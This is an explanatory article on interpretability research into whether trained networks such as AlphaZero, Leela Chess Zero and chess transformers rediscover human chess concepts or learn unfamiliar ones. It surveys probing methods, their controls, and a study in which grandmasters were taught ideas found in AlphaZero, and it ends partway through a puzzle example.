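# When Trained Networks Rediscover Human Expert Concepts and When They Find Alien Ones

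## What it means for a network to share a human concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by changing them a little at a time until the program performs well at some task. Engineers therefore know how a network learns and how well it performs, but usually not what it has learned. Researchers have found that some trained networks contain ideas that human specialists named long ago, such as king safety in chess. Other networks perform just as well using methods that no textbook describes, and some very capable ones lack an idea that every beginner has.

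Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread one concept over many of its units. By 2014 researchers could display what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and they found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Between 2016 and 2019 many groups reported that they could extract grammatical information from language networks. Barez and colleagues warn that finding information in a network does not by itself settle what one may conclude from its presence. Much of the disagreement over shared and alien concepts is about which conclusions such findings support.

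A network takes its input as a list of numbers. For a chess program, most of them record which kind of piece stands on which square. A layer forms many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each through a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. The unit that computes one activation is a neuron. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has 20 such stages with 16,384 activations after each, and it outputs a set of preferences over the next move and a forecast of the result. The weights start random, and each training step measures the error in the outputs and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) ran a million of these steps on games that the program played against itself, and nothing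 in the procedure specified concepts such as the passed pawn.

### Why good performance does not settle it

A network that solves the same tasks as people doesn't necessarily have the concepts people use to solve them. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes. The network could score highly by using the object's shape, which is part of what makes a shoe a shoe, or shoelaces, a cue that people use too. It could also score highly by using a texture that predicts sweaters very well but that people ignore, or a background colour that happened to accompany sweaters in the training pictures.

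Freiesleben concludes that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. So the features it learns are general, though not necessarily human. Faint noise that no person would notice can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and a person's concept of a panda does not fail in that way. Freiesleben follows Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that such errors often come from features that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but that people do not rely on. He also speculates that, for pure prediction, the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. This would be hard to check, but the argument does not depend on it. If several strategies earn the same score,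 researchers cannot infer the strategy from the score and have to examine the network itself.

### Two definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept very minimally, as a function that takes an input and returns a number. The bishop pair, for example, is the function that returns 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Mobility is a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. With this definition, a computer can evaluate a concept on a hundred thousand positions without human help. But the definition is too broad, because it includes functions that are useless to chess players, such as one that returns 1 whenever the number of pawns on the board is prime. It also ties a concept to one person's formula. McGrath and colleagues took many of theirs from the chess engine Stockfish 8, and they acknowledge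 that other engines, or any individual grandmaster, would judge positions differently.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can teach to another, who can then use it, and that contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who knows what a beak is can use the idea to recognise birds she has never seen. The prime-pawn function fails this test, since learning it would improve nobody's chess. A concept in this sense needs no name or prewritten formula, so the definition is better suited to unfamiliar ideas. But it is slower to apply, and the outcome depends on the pupil. A lesson may fail because there was nothing to teach, or because the idea was too hard or the examples were poor.

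Schut and colleagues also represent these cases as two overlapping sets, H for what people represent and M for what the machine represents. The overlap, M∩H, contains the shared concepts. When the people are specialists, these are human expert concepts, ideas that they use in their field and can define or label. The part of M outside H contains machine-specific concepts, which many writers call alien. The network represents and reuses this information, but people have no ready name for it. The part of H outside M contains missing concepts, ideas that experts rely on but a capable network does not represent reliably.

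Convergence is the process by which a network's learned concepts come to match those of human experts. This differs from agreement between networks, since two separately trained networks might well share a concept that no person has. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so a chess concept specific to machines becomes human when a grandmaster learns it. Having a concept is a matter of degree. For example, a child who adds positive numbers correctly but stumbles over negative ones has more or less learned addition.

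### Probes and their controls

The simplest way to look for a concept in a network is with a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the concept. The probe computes g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on inputs whose concept value she knows, then tests the probe on new ones. McGrath and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the concept on its own, and its success would then reflect the probe rather than the network.

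For concepts with a range of values, the usual score is r², the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here c_m is the true concept value for input m, g_m is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average true value. The formula gives 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always returns the average. Suppose a mobility score is 0, 2, 4 and 6 in four chess positions. A researcher fits one probe to a middle layer and another to the raw description of the board.

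| Position | True value | Probe on middle layer | Probe on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The average is 3, so the denominator is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The squared errors of the middle-layer probe add up to 2, which gives r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Those of the raw-input probe add up to 10, which gives 0.5. (For yes-or-no concepts McGrath and colleagues use accuracy instead, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.)

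The second probe is a control. A score of 0.9 is less impressive if half of the variation was easy to predict before the network had done anything. A layer can't add information about the position, because the board already determines everything, but it can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use, much as decrypting a photograph makes it viewable without adding information to it.

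Two more controls are random labels and an untrained network. If a probe also succeeds on random labels, it is separating arbitrary points rather than finding a concept. If it succeeds on an untrained network, its success isn't due to training, since even random weights spread an input over many more numbers, which gives the probe more features to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions predictive of emotion because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The evidence for a claimed concept is therefore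 weak if nobody has checked it against an untrained network.

Even a probe that passes every control may have found something that merely correlates with the concept. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, a probe for basketballs may be a probe for orange. Testing on new pictures from the same collection will not expose the mistake, because the correlation holds in those pictures too. There is also no particular value of r² at which a concept starts to be present.

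Low scores are even harder to interpret because they have several possible explanations. The network might represent every possible capture of a queen square by square, while a probe with few non-zero weights covers only the squares where queens are usually captured. The network might encode the concept in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can extract. Or it might detect the same threats as the human formula but assign them different values. It is therefore much easier to show that a network shares a concept than to show that it lacks one. Probes cannot find machine-specific concepts at all, because researchers can fit a probe only to something they have already thought to label.

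### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can be trained without labels. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large set: z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and nearly all of the f are zero for any one input. Researchers then gather the inputs on which a feature is strongest and compare them with human labels. In principle, this can turn up concepts nobody was looking for. But a feature that matches no label could be a machine-specific concept, a human concept missing from the labels, or a by-product of the autoencoder. The known failures that Barez and colleagues list include dead features, duplicated features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start.

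A match with a label can also mean rather little. Freiesleben examined network dissection, an older method that compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region a person marked as showing a concept. Its developers, Bau and colleagues, accepted a match when the two regions shared 4% of their combined area. Their best examples reached about 30%, and in one network as many as 37 units counted as detectors of "airplane".

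Interventions give stronger evidence. The researcher changes activations and checks whether the output changes as expected for the concept. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's effect on the prediction. The units from network dissection did poorly on this second condition. Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Researchers can also intervene along a direction in activation space instead of on individual units. Kim and colleagues fitted a probe for a concept such as "red" and then tested how a small change in activations along the probe's direction would affect a classifier's output for fire engines.

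Interventions have problems too, as McGrath and colleagues show with a chess example. Suppose a queen is pinned in front of its own king. Moving the queen away so that it can't be captured also puts the king in check, so one edit changes two concepts. Editing the activations directly avoids this but may push the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its outputs mean little. The basketball problem also remains. If the direction really stands for orange, pushing along it will still change how the network classifies basketballs. An intervention shows that the network uses those activations, but whether it also shows that the researcher has named them correctly depends on how specific her prediction was.

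### Neurons or directions

Researchers have also disagreed about where in a network to look for concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A common example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues define as a network linearly representing more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts must then share neurons, and each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to recover these directions.

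Several results from 2026 have reopened the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

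*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promotes the name John both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same. Much of the old puzzle about neurons that seem to represent unrelated concepts may have come from judging them by their inputs alone.

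*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some mixed unrelated ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% against 37.9% within the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed for each word or word fragment still rose about twentyfold. Each part may therefore be understandable even though the full explanation gets longer as models grow. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment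 Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood.

This dispute matters less to the question of shared concepts than one might expect, because a concept that lies along a direction through a thousand neurons is as much shared as one that sits in a single neuron. If most neurons do have a single function, researchers can often skip the second network and avoid the artefacts it introduces. Probes would still be useful, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

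A neuron can also be readable without representing an expert concept, as the one for "John" shows. These findings come from language models, which learn from text that people wrote, and from image models that learn categories people chose, so the human ideas could have come from the data. McGrath and colleagues raised this concern about earlier findings in 2021, so they studied AlphaZero, which was trained without human games.

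## Human chess concepts that AlphaZero learned by itself

AlphaZero is a strong test of convergence because it learned chess without human games or hand-written advice about good play. Any human concepts that appear in it therefore probably come from the game itself rather than from imitation. AlphaZero also plays far better than any person, whereas the language and image networks in which researchers had already found human concepts did not outperform people.

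AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from combining its network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search explores possible continuations, using the network's move probabilities to choose which ones to try and its forecasts of the game's result to judge the resulting positions. In the training games, it ran 800 simulations before each move. Training then shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its forecasts towards the actual results. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search, so their findings describe something like a player's first impression of a position.

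### Probing every layer throughout training

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judges positions using rules its programmers wrote by hand. Stockfish 8 computes separate scores for material (the value of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility, threats, passed pawns and other features, then combines them into a total. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, mostly simpler ones, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.

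The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on about 30,000 others. They fitted a new probe for every concept at each of the 20 layers, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during training. The result for each concept is a grid of scores, with layer depth along one side and training time along the other. Every grid includes two controls, the raw board along one edge and the untrained network along another. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

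For many concepts, the scores stay low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then rise quickly. In the trained network, they typically climb over the first ten or so layers and then level off. Even Stockfish's total score, which combines all the others, can be predicted with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results, so the pattern wasn't an accident of one run.

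Some of the concepts require looking ahead, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were her turn. The probe's accuracy for this concept keeps rising through all 20 layers, which suggests that the network works out some consequences of the opponent's moves without help from the search.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The pattern appeared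 in the first combination of concept, layer and training step that they tried, which makes it less likely to be a chance finding.

Probes did poorly on several concepts about pawns, such as how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as her bishop, and a few concepts scored near zero everywhere. McGrath and colleagues suspect their method is the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, which puts a probe limited to a few activations at a disadvantage. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and AlphaZero may lack some of these concepts.

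In well-trained networks, the probe scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance (which compares the mix of pieces on each side) peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A simpler measure of material, which just adds up standard piece values, becomes easier to predict in deeper layers. So the network seems to still represent who has more material, even as it departs from Stockfish's way of scoring it.

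McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result from human concepts alone. Using only the differences in piece counts, they recovered piece values close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. When they used six Stockfish scores instead, material mattered early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. These results are correlations, so they don't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to make its forecast.

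McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations in each of AlphaZero's layers into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. Some patterns in the early layers were easy to interpret, such as one that showed the squares a player's diagonally moving pieces could reach and another that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Much of the disagreement since then is about the later layers, where most patterns remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues said that these layers might be selecting moves or computing features outside the researchers' list of concepts.

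### How AlphaZero's play developed

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the network was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. The Stockfish scores became useful for predicting the network's forecasts in roughly the same order.

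Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check this, the team had versions from different stages of training play each other from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The version at 64,000 training steps outperformed the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings, which means an expected score of about 89%, and by 343 in the quiet ones. For the next pair, the leads were 152 and 123. The differences between sharp and quiet openings are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

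The history of AlphaZero's openings looks much less human. The untrained network gives roughly equal weight to all 20 possible first moves, so their entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, is about log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits on average over three training runs. Human players' first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, they nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play.

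This comparison requires caution because only 135 of the recorded human games date from before 1800, and they come from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. Its training also deliberately adds randomness so that it keeps trying different moves. Still, AlphaZero clearly did not repeat the history of human chess. It adopted the standard openings quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, around the time when many concepts became easy to predict. For example, the share it gave to the four most popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

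Separate training runs also favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are the Berlin Defence and a traditional pawn move. Human experts long considered the Berlin Defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave it about 90% of their preference, and the other two gave nearly as much to the pawn move. Current theory regards the replies as about equally good, which may be why training could settle on either. Training runs can therefore learn very similar concepts and still choose different moves.

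### Whether a network uses its concepts: evidence from Hex

The AlphaZero probes can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested for both in Hex, a game in which players take turns filling hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. They used an AlphaZero-style agent that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board.

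Lovering and colleagues chose nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest, the bridge, is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't stop the pieces from connecting. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards to train and test the probes. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves all the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They counted only the accuracy a probe achieved beyond this control.

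To test whether the agent could use each concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions per concept in which it would win only if it made the right replies. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A good human player never wastes a move on a dead cell, but the trained agent did so in about a quarter of the tests. The probes for this concept were also weaker. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no incentive to avoid a wasted move if it doesn't change who wins. If this is right, training does little to teach a network an expert concept that doesn't affect its reward, however basic the concept seems to people.

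The timing of these improvements also suggests where the concepts came from. The agent began to pass the tests of whether it used the concepts before the probes' accuracy began to improve, and it passed them with search before the network could pass them alone. It seems that the search first found the concepts by trying out continuations, and the network then learned them by imitating the search. AlphaZero may have acquired its chess concepts in a similar way, though nobody has shown this directly.

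In Hex, the layer where probes most easily found a concept depended on how soon the concept mattered. This was one of the final layers when a bridge was already connected to both edges, so that using it would win at once, and a middle layer when the bridge was only a useful piece of a longer plan. This could be because the final layers mainly hold information needed for the next move.

The study did not alter any activations, so it can't show that the information the probes found produced the moves. Also, every test of a connecting concept involved a nearly complete chain, so an agent could pass by following a general rule about blocking such chains. But the scores differed between concepts, which suggests that this rule does not fully explain the results.

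### Do the deeper layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly characters describing the board. Unlike AlphaZero, this network learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions.

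The researchers probed for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Probe accuracy reached about 85% at best in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that the layers responsible for strong play drift towards alien representations.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to ordinary chess did worse on these positions, and Lomasov and colleagues inferred that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract concepts. They put the drop at 10–20%, but the drops in their table range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending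 on the concept and the kind of probe. Their best method's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, but only from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

These samples are small enough that several of the drops could be noise. In a test with 40 positions that contain a concept and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 points. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions often did even worse than those fitted to ordinary chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that such positions are harder for the network to interpret, but a probe with 1,024 inputs and a few dozen examples would be unreliable even if they weren't. McGrath and colleagues trained every probe on at least 50,000 positions. The third kind of probe read the activations for the whole sequence rather than a single token, so it had more information than the others. It still scored lowest, which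 suggests that the amount of data or the fitting procedure limited its accuracy.

Even a reliable drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 would be ambiguous, because a probe fitted to ordinary positions may have learned a feature that merely accompanies the concept in those positions, such as a typical pawn structure from a common opening. The probe would then fail on Chess960 positions even if the network represented the concept well. Lomasov and colleagues' claim about the network's behaviour is better supported, since its play becomes much weaker in Chess960.

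The decline with depth is more credible, because McGrath and colleagues, using far more data, saw a similar decline for threats and material. But a linear probe's failure shows only that the probe can't read the concept in that layer. We would expect this if the network used the concept early and then discarded or re-encoded it. Calling the deeper layers alien would require evidence about what replaced the human concepts, which falling accuracy doesn't provide.

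This fading happens across the layers of a single network, so it doesn't mean that networks become less human as they get stronger. Most of the concepts became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved during training, although McGrath and colleagues report that its match with Stockfish's threats score eventually weakened again. Some concepts also remain clear in later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero represents the bishop pair most clearly in its middle to late layers, very late in training.

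Two studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns in the same way as AlphaZero, give a better idea of what late layers do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that chooses moves, to get the move the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing. They then had these truncated networks play each other. The rating was 609 after the first of 15 layers, 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 for the full network, so the last three layers account for about half of the full network's rating.

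Sandmann and colleagues could describe part of the change across these layers in Stockfish's terms, even though one might expect the most alien computation there. For each legal move, they calculated how much it would raise or lower a concept's score, then averaged these changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

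One can calculate such averages for any program that chooses moves, whatever happens inside it, so an intervention provides better evidence. The researchers used chess puzzles in which the solution is often a sacrifice, which a cautious player may miss. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 92.4% of the puzzles, up from 88.6%. Random shifts helped much less. So the late layers contain a preference that a human player would recognise as caution, and it affects the moves. Sandmann and colleagues add that the network probably also encodes features that don't fit Stockfish's formulas.

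In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for the parts of a larger Leela network instead of starting from a list of concepts. These replacements resemble sparse autoencoders, but they reproduce what each part computes rather than only reconstructing its activations. Each layer has two replacements with 16,384 features each, of which 30 are active per square. The researchers looked at where a feature was strongest, guessed its meaning and wrote the guess as a rule a computer could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

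| Layer (0–14) | Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 13 | A square where the queen or a rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14 | The square the preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 14 | The square the preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
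| 14 | Any square, when the network expects to lose | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The readable features in Leela's last layer are about which move to play and who is winning, rather than strategic themes such as knight outposts. This fits the network's design, since it scores each move from the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Lin and colleagues also found that the information affecting a move gathers on these two squares in deeper layers. A probe for a strategic theme could easily fail here even if the layer isn't alien in any interesting sense. However, Lomasov and colleagues probed a different network, and nobody has done the same analysis on it.

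Lin and colleagues tested some features by changing their activations. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%. One feature marks the squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. It was active on a neighbouring square but not on the pawn's. When the researchers copied its activation to the pawn's square, as if the rook were defending the pawn, the probability of the capture fell to 9.3%. A chess player would predict this drop from the feature's label, so the network seems to use the concept as well as represent it.

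The precision figures are more convincing than some of the recall figures. For example, the feature for the starting square of a move is active on only 1.7% of such squares, so it must respond to something narrower that the rule doesn't capture. Lin and colleagues think the network often makes finer distinctions than their rules do. They also asked three chess players to rate the consistency of the features from 1 to 5. The two kinds of sparse feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while individual neurons averaged 2.05. This fits the researchers' view that superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

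Lin and colleagues published a table of 21 features, which they chose from about 490,000 because they could interpret them. The table shows that human concepts exist even in the deepest layers, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Some of the unlabelled features may be machine-specific concepts, like those Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

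## Chess ideas that grandmasters had to be taught

Probes that depend on human labels can't find ideas people don't have, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. When its search chooses one line of play over another, something in the network's activations probably differs between the two, and that difference may correspond to an idea nobody has named. They posted the study in 2023 and published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. The study ends by testing whether four of the world's best players could learn such ideas from examples.

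### Separating good plans from worse ones

Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The network presumably learned the ideas behind these differences late in training, so they are less likely to be elementary.

For each position, the researchers took the line that AlphaZero's search chose and several lines it rated lower or explored less, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then solved this problem:

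$$\min \lVert v_{c,l}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_{c,l}\cdot z^{+}_{t,l} \;\ge\; v_{c,l}\cdot z^{-}_{t,l,j} \quad \text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le \tilde{T}$$

Here v is the concept vector, which has one weight for each activation in layer l. The vector z⁺ contains the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ contains those at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the chosen line, and T̃ is the latest branching point. The objective is to minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero.

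Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (1, 4, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 2, 2) on a worse one. The sparsest vector that scores the chosen line higher would put all its weight on the second activation. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version has to require some margin between the lines. A good plan may also avoid something, such as losing a piece, so the researchers reversed the inequality for these cases. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

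A vector that satisfies the constraints is easy to find, because a layer of 16,384 activations provides 16,384 adjustable weights and one position supplies far fewer inequalities. Some vector will nearly always separate the lines, but it may do so through a quirk of that position. Most of the work is therefore choosing where to search and which vectors to discard.

Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23 of AlphaZero's network. To choose them, they passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then compared the rank of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions each set covers. At layer 19, the last of the main layers, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. Layer 23, which produces the move preferences, had a smaller gap (6,771 against 6,544). The raw board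 descriptions had a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's positions than for the human ones (728 against 730), so AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied to begin with.

A 5% gap in rank at layer 19 is only suggestive. Even faint directions add to the rank, and a direction need not be a concept. AlphaZero also trained on games like its own, so we would expect its network to distinguish positions from those games more finely even if they contained no new ideas.

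### Teachable and new

Schut and colleagues define a concept as something one agent can teach another, so they tested whether each candidate vector could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was the latest version that chose the same move as the full version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the full version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

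In the published examples, the pupil was a checkpoint from step 16,000 of training, and it learned much more from the prototypes than from the random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. It also improved more than the control when tested on random positions, so it seems to have learned some generally useful chess from the prototypes along with the concept.

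This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the pupil agree with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. A candidate could fail because earlier versions already played such positions well, as they would if the idea were elementary, or because the lessons didn't help, so the percentage doesn't measure how many ideas the method couldn't teach.

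The last filter was for novelty. The researchers computed a set of basis directions for the activations from AlphaZero's games and another for those from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

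This filter compares a concept with people's games, which show only part of what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely trust it enough to use it. The comparison also favours AlphaZero because the candidate concepts came from its games, and a familiar idea extracted from those games could have the same advantage.

### The test with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess about the preprint. Each player worked on three or four concepts that no other player was given, in three phases with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first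 or last phase and never gave the players labels for the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The 2025 version lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16, or 44%.)

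Every grandmaster improved, but the total gain was only 11 puzzles. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this pattern of rises and falls would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. As a cruder check, if rises and falls were equally likely among the ten concepts whose scores changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the gain could be due to luck or to an easier second set of puzzles.

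In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White's ninth move, which develops a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero selected 9.Bg5.

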